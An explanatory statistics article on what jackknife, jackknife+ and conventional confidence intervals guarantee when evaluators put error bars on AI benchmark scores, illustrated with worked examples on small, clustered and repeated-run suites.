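# Jackknife coverage guarantees and the error bars on AI capability benchmarks

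## What a jackknife interval promises and what a benchmark error bar promises

A test suite, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, on which researchers score AI models. On many suites a model either passes or fails each item, and its score, or accuracy, is the share of items it passes. Suites vary widely in size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) lists 164 items for the Python coding suite HumanEval and 5,000 for the mathematics suite MATH. A model would score a little differently on other items, or on a second attempt at the same ones, so some evaluators print an error bar beside the score. The error bar is a range they compute from the same right and wrong answers as the score.

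The jackknife estimates uncertainty by leaving out one data point at a time and repeating the calculation on the rest. Some recent versions come with a proof that the resulting interval contains a new observation with at least a stated probability, even in small samples and whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee does not cover the average that a benchmark error bar usually describes, though its validity in small samples is appealing for test suites, which often have only a few hundred items.

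The running example is a suite of 200 items, ten from each of 20 sources. The sources could be passages of text with questions on each. A model answers 140 items correctly, so its score is 0.70.

### Coverage and the two kinds of interval

An interval's estimand is the quantity it should contain, and coverage is the probability that it does. Statisticians write the target coverage as 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. Coverage is a property of the procedure, not of any one interval. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, a procedure with 90% coverage would produce an interval containing the estimand in 90% of the repetitions. This percentage is meaningful only if evaluators specify what a repetition involves, which could be new answers to the same items or new answers to new items.

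A confidence interval is meant to contain a fixed unknown number, such as a mean accuracy. A prediction interval is meant to contain one new observation, which is random. Given n data points with features X and outcomes Y, a prediction interval C satisfies P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α, where the probability is over both the n old points and the new one. More data can shrink a confidence interval towards zero width, but a prediction interval also has to allow for the variation in individual outcomes, which more data do not reduce. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, illustrate the difference with outcomes that behave like fair coin flips. The shortest confidence interval for the mean is the single point 0.5, but a 90% prediction set has to include both outcomes in at least 80% of new cases, even with unlimited data.

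Prediction guarantees of this kind require the old and new data points to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives two ordinary ways for this to arise: independent draws from one distribution, and random draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable points need not be independent, but the new point could just as well have been any of the old ones, so its rank among all n + 1 is equally likely to be any position (setting ties aside). The running example strains this condition because a model tends to get the ten questions on a passage right or wrong together, and a question on a twenty-first passage would not have this link to any of the old ones.

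### Four estimands

An evaluator who reports "70%, plus or minus something" may have any of four quantities in mind.

**Fixed-suite accuracy** is the model's accuracy on exactly these 200 items. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) treat the suite as a finite population in which every item has a fixed result, 0 or 1. Uncertainty then arises only because the evaluator runs the model on some of the items. Someone who ran all 200 and took the results as final would know the accuracy, 0.70, and need no error bar. Wu and colleagues chose this estimand partly because curated suites often contain adversarial and edge cases and need not represent any wider population of user queries.

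Language models usually sample their answers, though, and can pass an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, therefore keeps the items fixed and gives each one its own success probability. Fixed-suite accuracy is the average of those probabilities, and only the variation between attempts counts as noise. In an extreme case that Ye describes, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The score is then 0.5 on every repetition and has no sampling noise, even though the results vary across problems as much as coin flips would.

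**Population accuracy** is the mean accuracy over all questions of the kind that the suite contains. Miller treats the items as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population" of questions and builds the error bar for the mean of that population. The conventional error bar, which an evaluator computes from the spread of scores across items, has the same estimand even if the evaluator doesn't state it. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction in its *New Report*, which separates "benchmark accuracy" on the included questions from "generalized accuracy" on the broader universe of similar ones. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

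The width of the interval depends heavily on whether it is meant to cover new problems or only the fixed set. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. An evaluator might pool one model's 495 results under a prompt and treat them as independent. For the median model, the resulting interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Both errors arise because a model's results on the same problem usually agree. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Five runs on one problem therefore give little more information about other problems than one run does, so the pooled count overstates the sample size. For the fixed set, most of the variation in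 the pooled results comes from stable differences in difficulty between problems, which should not count as noise.

Running a model more times on each problem narrows both intervals, but the population interval soon stops narrowing much. On the programming problems, Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited runs would make the population interval at most 14% narrower than a single run per problem for the median model, and 23% narrower for the model that gained most. The interval for fixed-suite accuracy keeps shrinking toward zero as runs are added. Ye simulated suites of 1,000 problems and estimated a quantity close to the share of problems a model can ever solve. The median width of the fixed-suite interval fell from 0.149 at 32 runs per problem to 0.032 at 512 runs. The interval for the corresponding population quantity would still need a width of 0.057 even if every problem's success probability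 were known exactly, because a different sample of 1,000 problems would give a different answer.

**The single-item result** is whether the model will pass one particular item that nobody has tried yet. This matters to a buyer with a single task. Even a narrow confidence interval around 0.70 leaves this result uncertain, because a model with an accuracy of exactly 0.70 still fails three items in ten.

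**An unseen score** is this model's score on a benchmark suite it has not been tested on, or a new model's score on this suite. BenchPress, the method in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), predicts such scores by filling in the missing cells in a table of scores by model and suite. Each data point here is a whole score, so exchangeability has to hold between models or between suites.

| Estimand | In the running example | What varies between repetitions | Interval that addresses it |
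|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-suite accuracy | Expected score on these 200 items | The model's answers, or the choice of items if the evaluator runs only some | Confidence interval that ignores differences in difficulty between items |
| Population accuracy | Mean accuracy on all questions like these | The items and the answers | Confidence interval; the conventional error bar |
| Single-item result | Pass or fail on a 201st item | The 200 items, the new item and the answers | Prediction interval, with one item as a data point |
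| Unseen score | This model's score on another suite, or another model's score on this one | The models or suites in the data, and the new one | Prediction interval, with one score as a data point |

### Two methods called the jackknife

Maurice Quenouille introduced the original jackknife in 1949 and refined it in 1956, and John Tukey extended and named it in 1958. It measures the bias and variance of an estimate. The analyst computes the estimate n times, leaving out a different data point each time. To estimate the bias, the analyst subtracts the full-sample estimate from the average of these n values and multiplies the result by n − 1. To estimate the variance, the analyst adds up the squared deviations of the n values from their average and multiplies the sum by (n − 1)/n.

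In the running example, dropping a correct answer leaves 139 out of 199, or 0.698, and dropping a wrong one leaves 140 out of 199, or 0.704. The estimated bias is zero, and the estimated standard error is 0.032, exactly what the textbook formula for the standard error of a mean gives. A 90% confidence interval then runs from about 0.65 to 0.75. This interval assumes that the mean is approximately normally distributed, and no theorem guarantees its coverage at n = 200 or any other finite size. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise note that the validity of confidence intervals from resampling methods in general depends on regularity conditions.

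The leave-one-out prediction interval borrows the jackknife's name and deletion step for another purpose. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that starts by fitting a model to all the data points except one, predicting the omitted point, and recording the absolute error, called the leave-one-out residual. The procedure repeats this for every point, then fits the model to all the data, predicts the new observation, and extends the interval above and below that prediction by the 1 − α quantile of the residuals. Each point is omitted in turn because a model has usually overfitted its training points, so its errors on them are too small to represent its error on a new one.

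The plain jackknife interval has no universal coverage guarantee, and Barber and colleagues construct cases in which its coverage is zero. Their jackknife+, which also uses the leave-one-out models' predictions at the new point, has coverage of at least 1 − 2α for any exchangeable data.

Both methods can start from the same 200 refits. Quenouille and Tukey's method uses the differences among the refits, which are about 0.005 here. The prediction interval uses the distance between each refit and the item it left out, which is 0.30 or 0.70 here.

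### A 90% interval for one right-or-wrong item

Suppose an evaluator wants a 90% leave-one-out interval for the model's result on a 201st item and knows only that the item resembles the others. The natural prediction is the share of correct answers so far, 0.70.

1. Leave out an item the model got right. The other 199 give a prediction of 0.698, the true result is 1, and the residual is 0.302. This happens 140 times.
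2. Leave out an item the model got wrong. The prediction is 0.704, the true result is 0, and the residual is 0.704. This happens 60 times.
3. Sort the 200 residuals. The 90% quantile is the one at rank 0.9 × 201, rounded up, which is the 181st smallest. (The count is 201 because the new item takes a place in the ranking too.) The lowest 140 residuals are all 0.302, so the 181st is 0.704.
4. The interval is 0.70 ± 0.704, or −0.004 to 1.404.

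The result can only be 0 or 1, and the interval contains both. So does the jackknife+ interval, which runs from 0 to 1.41. Its guarantee of at least 80% coverage holds because an interval that includes every possible outcome must include the one that occurs, even if the items are not exchangeable. For the same reason, the evaluator learns nothing about the model from it. The same calculation gives an interval containing both outcomes for any number of correct answers from 20 to 180. The interval excludes failure only at 181 or more, and then it amounts to a forecast that the model will pass, which was already clear from the 90% accuracy.

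A better method would not solve this problem. Suppose an evaluator knows that the model passes exactly 70% of such items but cannot tell which ones. Forecasting "pass" every time is right 70% of the time. To reach 90%, the evaluator has to answer "pass or fail" for at least two thirds of the items. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, makes the general point that when a yes-or-no outcome is noisy, the set {0, 1} is often the only one with guaranteed coverage, even for someone who knows the distribution. She concludes that predictive coverage is not a meaningful target for such outcomes.

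If features of the items separated those the model nearly always passes from those it nearly always fails, many of the sets would shrink to a single outcome. The data from Zhou and colleagues suggest that many coding problems fall into one of these two groups. It is easy to tell which group a problem belongs to after five runs, but a prediction for an untried problem has to rely on features that are visible before any run.

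Barber shows that when the features vary so finely that no two items share the same values, any procedure that covers a new item's success probability for every possible distribution must also cover its right-or-wrong result. The procedure's intervals for the probability must therefore be wide, just as intervals for the result must be. If every item had a success probability of 0.70, her lower bound on the expected width of a 90% interval would be 0.83, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound does not fall as the number of items grows.

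Short intervals are possible when the evaluator estimates a coarser quantity. Gupta and colleagues note that if the predictor gives every case the same value, a short interval around the observed mean is valid without further assumptions about the distribution. In the running example, this is a confidence interval for population accuracy, and the jackknife+ theorem does not apply to it.

To keep the theorem's guarantee, the evaluator has to use larger units as data points, such as the score on a whole source or a whole suite. These scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so an interval can exclude some possible values. However, this leaves far fewer data points. With the 20 sources as data points, the 90% quantile is the 19th smallest of the 20 residuals, so the second-largest residual determines the interval's width. With fewer than nine data points, the required rank exceeds the number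 of residuals, and the 90% interval is infinitely wide.

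## How error bars on capability scores are computed

Most benchmark error bars are meant to have 95% coverage, and evaluators can compute them in several ways. The methods give nearly the same interval on thousands of independent items, but their intervals differ more when the suite is small, when the model gets almost everything right, or when the items come in groups.

### The normal approximation

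The most common method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows an approximately normal distribution, whatever the distribution of a single draw. The evaluator takes the item scores s₁ to sₙ, with mean s̄, and computes their sample variance S² = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1). The interval is

s̄ ± 1.96 × √(S²/n)

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean score. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. When each of n items scores 0 or 1 and the share correct is p, the standard error is close to √(p(1 − p)/n). In the running example this is √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 0.0324, so the error bar is 70% ± 6.4 points. This method assumes that the items are independent draws from one population and that there are enough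 of them for the mean score to be approximately normal.

In 2024, Miller found error bars "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer suites and made five recommendations, the first of which was to use this formula. The other four were to adjust the standard error when questions come in related groups, sample several answers per question to reduce noise, compare models by their differences on each question, and check in advance whether a suite is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

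Quenouille and Tukey's jackknife gave the same standard error in the running example, and a little algebra shows that it always does. Leaving out item i moves the mean from s̄ to s̄ + (s̄ − sᵢ)/(n − 1). The n leave-one-out means average exactly s̄, so their squared deviations add up to Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n − 1)². Multiplying by the jackknife factor (n − 1)/n gives Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n(n − 1)), which is S²/n. A jackknife error bar on an accuracy is therefore the same as the one from the normal approximation and gives no added protection in small samples.

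The standard error formula can give misleading intervals on a 30-item suite. If a model gets 27 items right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 0.055 and the interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%, past the highest possible accuracy. If it gets all 30 right, then p(1 − p) = 0 and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 30 right about one time in five. The jackknife also gives a zero-width interval in this case, because every leave-one-out mean is 100%.

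### Alternatives for small suites

The **Wilson interval**, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, changes where the standard error comes from. It contains every true accuracy θ for which the observed share p lies within 1.96 standard errors of θ, with the standard error computed from θ itself as √(θ(1 − θ)/n). Solving for θ gives, with z = 1.96,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

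This interval is centred on the share correct after adding about four imaginary items, half of them right and half wrong, rather than on p (Anglin, 2026, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*). This pulls the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large.

The **Clopper–Pearson interval** (1934) uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the accuracy at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the accuracy at which a result no better than the observed one would have that probability. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the lower end θ solves θ³⁰ = 0.025, which gives 88.4%. Coverage is at least 95% for every true accuracy and number of items, so population accuracy has a finite-sample guarantee that doesn't depend on a leave-one-out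 argument. The guarantee requires right-or-wrong scores and independent items, and the interval is often wider than it needs to be.

A **Bayesian interval** starts from a prior distribution over the true accuracy. With a uniform prior and k correct answers out of n, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its central 95%. Given the prior and the observed answers, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. This does not guarantee that 95% of such intervals would contain the true accuracy under repeated sampling, though one can still measure how often they do.

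The **item bootstrap** draws n items with replacement from the suite's n items, recomputes the mean, repeats this many times and reports the middle 95% of those means. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses 500 resamples of its 615 questions. The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, which helps with scores that are not simple averages. But it also treats the items as independent, and it can only reuse the observed results, so if the model got every item right, every resample has a perfect score and the interval has zero width.

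| Method | 27 of 30 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 79.3% to 100.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Item bootstrap (unlimited resamples) | 76.7% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 74.4% to 96.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5% to 97.9% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 74.2% to 96.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

For 140 correct out of 200, all five methods agree to within about half a point at either end.

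### How often the intervals contain the true accuracy

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for suites with fewer than a few hundred items. In their basic simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The normal and bootstrap intervals both did worse at smaller sizes, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their target coverage at every size.

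Much of the shortfall comes from perfect and zero scores. If the true accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, every count of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely, so a perfect or zero score has probability 2/(n + 1). Each produces a zero-width interval that misses the true accuracy. Such scores make up half of all evaluations at 3 items, 18% at 10, 6.5% at 30 and 2% at 100. At 100 items, they account for most of the 2.5-point shortfall.

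The Bayesian method had an advantage in this test because its prior was the same uniform distribution from which Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies. A 95% Bayesian interval has 95% coverage on average, by construction, when the prior matches that distribution. When the researchers drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small suites, though this problem faded with more items.

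Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a test without this advantage, using 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98% and 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of pass rate and size. The average coverage of nominal 95% intervals was:

| Items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
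| Item bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

Extreme pass rates lower the coverage in the first two rows. In its worst case, the normal approximation covered the true value only 16.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Wilson. Arawjo also drew small subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and treated the full-benchmark score as the true value. The normal approximation covered that score 84.9% of the time with 15 items and 94.9% with 100.

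Miller's position is more defensible than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper might suggest. Miller claimed that the central limit theorem works for "a large number of questions" and advised that new suites contain at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues accept the method for suites of thousands and deliberately set no cutoff. When accuracy is not close to 0% or 100%, the approximation is good well below 1,000 items. With a true accuracy of 70% and 200 independent items, for example, an exact binomial calculation shows that the interval has a coverage of about 94%. The method also uses one formula for partial credit, grouped questions, repeated runs and comparisons between models, whereas the basic Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals handle only independent right-or-wrong results.

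The disagreement is therefore about small suites and near-perfect scores, where the simulations support Bowyer and colleagues. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well on large suites. For small suites with partial credit, Arawjo recommends an interval computed on a transformed scale, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. In the simulations, its coverage stayed at about 95% for suites of 15 or more items. All of these results assume that items are independent, and coverage can fall much further when they are not.

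### Items that share a source

Suppose results within a source correlate at ρ = 0.2 in the running example, meaning that a fifth of the variance in results lies between sources. The scores of the 20 sources would then have a standard deviation of about 24 points, against 14 if all items were independent. With m items per source, the variance of the overall score grows by the design effect, a factor from survey statistics:

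1 + ρ(m − 1) = 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8

The standard error grows by a factor of √2.8 ≈ 1.67, so the half-width rises from 6.4 to 10.6 points. The 200 items provide about as much information as 71 independent ones. If an evaluator ignores the grouping and reports ±6.4 as a 95% interval, its coverage is roughly 76%.

Nobody knows ρ in advance, so Miller's clustered standard error estimates the extra variance from the data. For each pair of different items from the same source, it multiplies the two items' deviations from the overall mean. It sums these products over all sources, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If a model tends to get items from the same source right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error bar widens.

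Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three suites. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading suite RACE-H. At a ratio of 3.05, DROP's questions give as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval based on the ordinary standard error would cover the population accuracy about 48% of the time.

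The jackknife is useful here if the evaluator deletes a whole source at a time. With G sources of equal size, source means s̄_c and overall mean s̄, the jackknife variance is Σ(s̄_c − s̄)²/(G(G − 1)). Miller's formula divides the same sum by G², so for 20 sources the jackknife standard error is 2.6% larger. Both standard errors grow when results within a source agree, but the standard error from the item-by-item jackknife does not. Both methods still rely on the normal approximation, and the relevant sample is now the 20 sources.

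With so few sources, 1.96 is too small a multiplier because the variance estimate is noisy. The usual correction is to take the multiplier from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 sources it is 2.09, and the half-width in the running example becomes 11.3 points. Anglin builds both this correction and the design effect into a Wilson interval by replacing n with a smaller effective sample size. For a score of 140 out of 200 at ρ = 0.2, that interval runs from 57.8% to 79.9%.

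Anglin tested such methods on simulated texts from groups of people, with a mean accuracy of 90% and a correlation of about 0.1 within each person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval, a close relative of Wilson's, contained the true value 93.0% of the time after the design-effect adjustment alone and 94.7% after both corrections. A bootstrap that resampled whole people had 91.7% coverage, while one that resampled people and then texts within each person had 94.7%. Both bootstraps included a pseudo-person with one success and one failure to stabilise small samples. With only about three texts per person, the two-stage bootstrap's intervals were too wide.

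Bowyer and colleagues were more pessimistic about clustered standard errors. In their simulations of grouped items, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group had correct coverage on small suites. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal interval did. However, their test was severe, because they drew the group accuracies from a distribution that implies an average within-group correlation of about 0.6. The Bayesian model also again matched the process that generated the data. They knew of no ready-made frequentist method for grouped right-or-wrong results, but Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval now provides one, at least at moderate correlations.

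### Noise from the items and noise from the runs

Miller separates the noise from the choice of items from the noise in repeated runs. Let xᵢ be the model's average score on item i over many runs, let σᵢ² be the variance of its score from run to run, and let K be the number of runs per item. Then

variance of the mean score = (Var(x) + average σᵢ²/K)/n

Running each item more times shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) = 1/12 and the average σᵢ² is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The interval can therefore narrow by at most 42%, compared with at most 14% for the median model on Zhou and colleagues' coding problems.

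The evaluator can avoid the pooling error by averaging the K results for each item and then computing the standard error from those n averages. When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly, the evaluator can remove all run noise by scoring the probability the model assigns to the correct option.

Miller warns against removing run noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. In his example of a true-or-false suite, a model at temperature zero always passes the questions it previously had more than a one-half chance of passing, and always fails the rest. This eliminates run noise but triples Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs cannot reduce Var(x).

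*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of interval for its software-engineering suite. In October 2026, seven leading models attempted each of 100 tasks five times. The interval for the choice of tasks, which describes uncertainty about population accuracy, comes from applying the normal formula to the 100 task averages. It ranged from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. The run-to-run interval, which describes uncertainty about the expected score on these 100 tasks, comes from the spread of the five runs' total scores. It ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points.

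Even for that narrower purpose, five totals are a weak basis for an interval. The t multiplier for five totals is 2.78, but Vrdoljak and colleagues use 1.96. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest interval, ±0.4, although its results on a single task varied more between runs than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Variation of that size over 100 tasks and five runs implies a half-width of at least 1.5 points, so the five totals were probably this close by chance. Pooling the run-to-run variances of all 100 tasks would give a steadier estimate. The task-sampling interval is also limited because it treats the tasks as independent, although 17 experts wrote all 100.

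### Comparing two models

Most readers want to know whether one model is better than another. When both have attempted the same items, the evaluator can subtract their scores item by item and apply any of the methods for a mean to the differences. Hard items tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. If SE_A and SE_B are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' item scores, the paired standard error is

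√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, with a correlation of 0.42 between their task scores. The error bar on the 3.6-point lead would be ±7.2 points if the scores were treated as independent, but is ±5.5 points with the paired formula. Vrdoljak and colleagues' paired bootstrap puts the difference between −1.4 and +9.7 points, so the data do not show which model is better.

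Comparing two models' error bars by eye can also lead readers to miss a difference between them. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ± 4.3. These ranges overlap, but the paired interval for the difference runs from +1.6 to +10.5 percentage points, which excludes zero.

Pairing also affects how many items a comparison needs. In one of Miller's examples, where two models' scores correlate at 0.5 and there is no run noise, detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 969 independent questions. By the same formula, the smallest difference the running example's 200 items could reliably detect is 6.6 points, even if no two items shared a source. When there is run noise, more runs can help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

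Small suites are also a problem for paired comparisons, because only the items on which the two models disagree count, and there may be very few of them. In Arawjo's simulations of right-or-wrong scores, which included very lopsided disagreements, the bootstrap interval contained the true difference 62.9% of the time at 15 items and 88.6% at 100. Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction before applying a formula based on the normal distribution. Its average coverage was at least 96.7% at every size, and its worst-case coverage was 91.7%. The Bayesian paired method of Bowyer and colleagues was nearly as good on average, but Arawjo found that it gets worse beyond about 125 items.

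A leaderboard involves many comparisons at once, so some differences will look significant by chance. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a suite of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not statistically significant, although each would have passed a 5% test on its own. Item-level results were not public, so Chandrahas used an unpaired test, which probably overstates the number of ties. The test also ignores variation between MMLU's subjects, which has the opposite effect.

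### What evaluators publish

In 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, observed that most papers on language models did no significance testing. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models that year was a partial exception, since it gave confidence intervals. Miller judged some of these too wide, because fractional scores were given intervals computed with a formula for right-or-wrong answers. Miller also judged the intervals on reading comprehension probably too narrow, because the calculation didn't account for questions that shared a passage.

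Evaluators in 2026 do not consistently report error bars. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics, and notes that NIST now asks evaluators for confidence intervals in draft guidance. *MÖVE* (2026), a suite for the German public sector, says that leaderboards typically omit uncertainty estimates. Its own intervals come from resampling items within each dataset and then averaging across datasets. The datasets stay fixed, so the intervals reflect uncertainty from the sampling of items within each dataset but not from the choice of datasets.

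Many suites that test advanced abilities are small. Bowyer and colleagues list 15 problems in each AIME mathematics paper, 75 machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench, an average of 55 items per task in LiveBench, and about 300 problems in FrontierMath, where some of the 23 categories contain fewer than three. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard coding suite, has 500 items, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after an audit found serious faults in many of them. Newer coding suites written from scratch are smaller, with 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE and 113 in DeepSWE.

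Where such suites do have error bars, the bars may not measure what readers expect. The intervals on the public ExpertCrowd-SWE leaderboard account for the choice of tasks. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, DeepSWE and the command-line suite Terminal-Bench use intervals that reflect variation between runs and leave out the choice of tasks. In early October 2026, four models scored within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE, from 71.4% to 72.3%. For a pass-or-fail score near 72% on 113 tasks, an interval that allowed for the choice of tasks could be as wide as ±8.3 points, so another 113 tasks of the same kind could easily put the four models in a different order.

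## How leave-one-out prediction intervals get a worst-case guarantee

Leave-one-out prediction intervals let an evaluator predict a whole score, such as a model's result on a suite it hasn't attempted. Their guarantee relies on exchangeability, because the binomial probabilities behind the Clopper–Pearson interval can't be used for this. If the new data point could equally well have been any of the old ones, it is unlikely to be among the few that are hardest to predict from the rest. An interval that misses only those few points therefore has guaranteed coverage at any sample size.

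### Four intervals for an eleventh model

Suppose ten models have scores on two suites, A and B, and an eleventh has a score of 80 on A only (all scores are invented). A simple prediction rule assumes that the eleventh model's gap between the suites will equal the average gap for the other ten. Those ten score 10 points lower on B than on A on average, so the predicted score on B is 70.

To find out how far off such predictions tend to be, the evaluator leaves out each model in turn. Without model 9, for example, the average gap among the other nine models is 10.8 points. The rule predicts 76 − 10.8 = 65.2 for model 9, which scored 73.2, so its leave-one-out residual is 8.0. With the same average gap, the rule predicts 80 − 10.8 = 69.2 for the eleventh model.

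| Model left out | Suite A | Suite B | Residual | Prediction for the new model | Prediction − residual | Prediction + residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 44.7 | 3.0 | 69.7 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 43.2 | 2.0 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| 3 | 58 | 48.9 | 1.0 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| 4 | 61 | 46.5 | 5.0 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 75.5 |
| 5 | 64 | 57.6 | 4.0 | 69.6 | 65.6 | 73.6 |
| 6 | 67 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
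| 7 | 70 | 61.8 | 2.0 | 69.8 | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| 8 | 73 | 59.4 | 4.0 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| 9 | 76 | 73.2 | 8.0 | 69.2 | 61.2 | 77.2 |
| 10 | 79 | 63.6 | 6.0 | 70.6 | 64.6 | 76.6 |

Let f be the predictor fitted to all n points, f₋ᵢ the predictor fitted without point i, and Rᵢ = |Yᵢ − f₋ᵢ(Xᵢ)| the leave-one-out residual. X denotes the new point's features, here its suite A score. The methods below all use a rank r, which is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. For a 90% interval from ten points, 9.9 rounds up to r = 10, so each method uses the most extreme of its ten values.

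| Method | Lower end | Upper end | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife | f(X) minus the r-th smallest Rᵢ | f(X) plus the r-th smallest Rᵢ | 62.0 to 78.0 |
| Jackknife+ | r-th largest value of f₋ᵢ(X) − Rᵢ | r-th smallest value of f₋ᵢ(X) + Rᵢ | 61.2 to 77.2 |
| Jackknife-minmax | Smallest f₋ᵢ(X) minus the r-th smallest Rᵢ | Largest f₋ᵢ(X) plus the r-th smallest Rᵢ | 61.2 to 78.6 |
| CV+ | As jackknife+, but each fit leaves out a whole fold | As jackknife+, but each fit leaves out a whole fold | 62.4 to 77.2 |

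CV+ adapts jackknife+ to cross-validation. The evaluator splits the data into K equal groups, or folds, and leaves out one fold at a time, which takes K fits instead of n. With n folds of one point each, CV+ is the same as jackknife+. The CV+ interval in the table uses five folds of two consecutive models each.

The jackknife and jackknife+ intervals nearly agree here because removing any one model moves the prediction by at most 0.8 points. The jackknife+ interval need not be symmetric about f(X), and in extreme cases it doesn't contain f(X). But at any target coverage of 50% or more, it contains the median of the leave-one-out predictions, which is 70.0 in this example. The jackknife-minmax interval always contains the jackknife+ interval.

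### How the plain jackknife can miss every time

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple case in which the plain jackknife has zero coverage. Every outcome is 0, and the algorithm uses only the number of data points, predicting 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd. With 11 data points, every leave-one-out fit uses 10 points and predicts 0, so all the residuals are 0. The full fit uses 11 points and predicts 1. The jackknife interval is therefore the single point 1, which never contains the new outcome because that outcome is always 0.

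A wider interval would not necessarily help. Barber and colleagues construct an algorithm that predicts 0 at any point in its training data and n, the number of training points, everywhere else. The true outcome is again always 0. With ten data points, each leave-one-out fit uses nine and has an error of 9 on the point it left out. The full fit predicts 10 for a new point, so the jackknife interval runs from 1 to 19 and misses the true outcome. It misses because the algorithm always does slightly worse with one more data point, and the interval allows only for the errors of the smaller fits.

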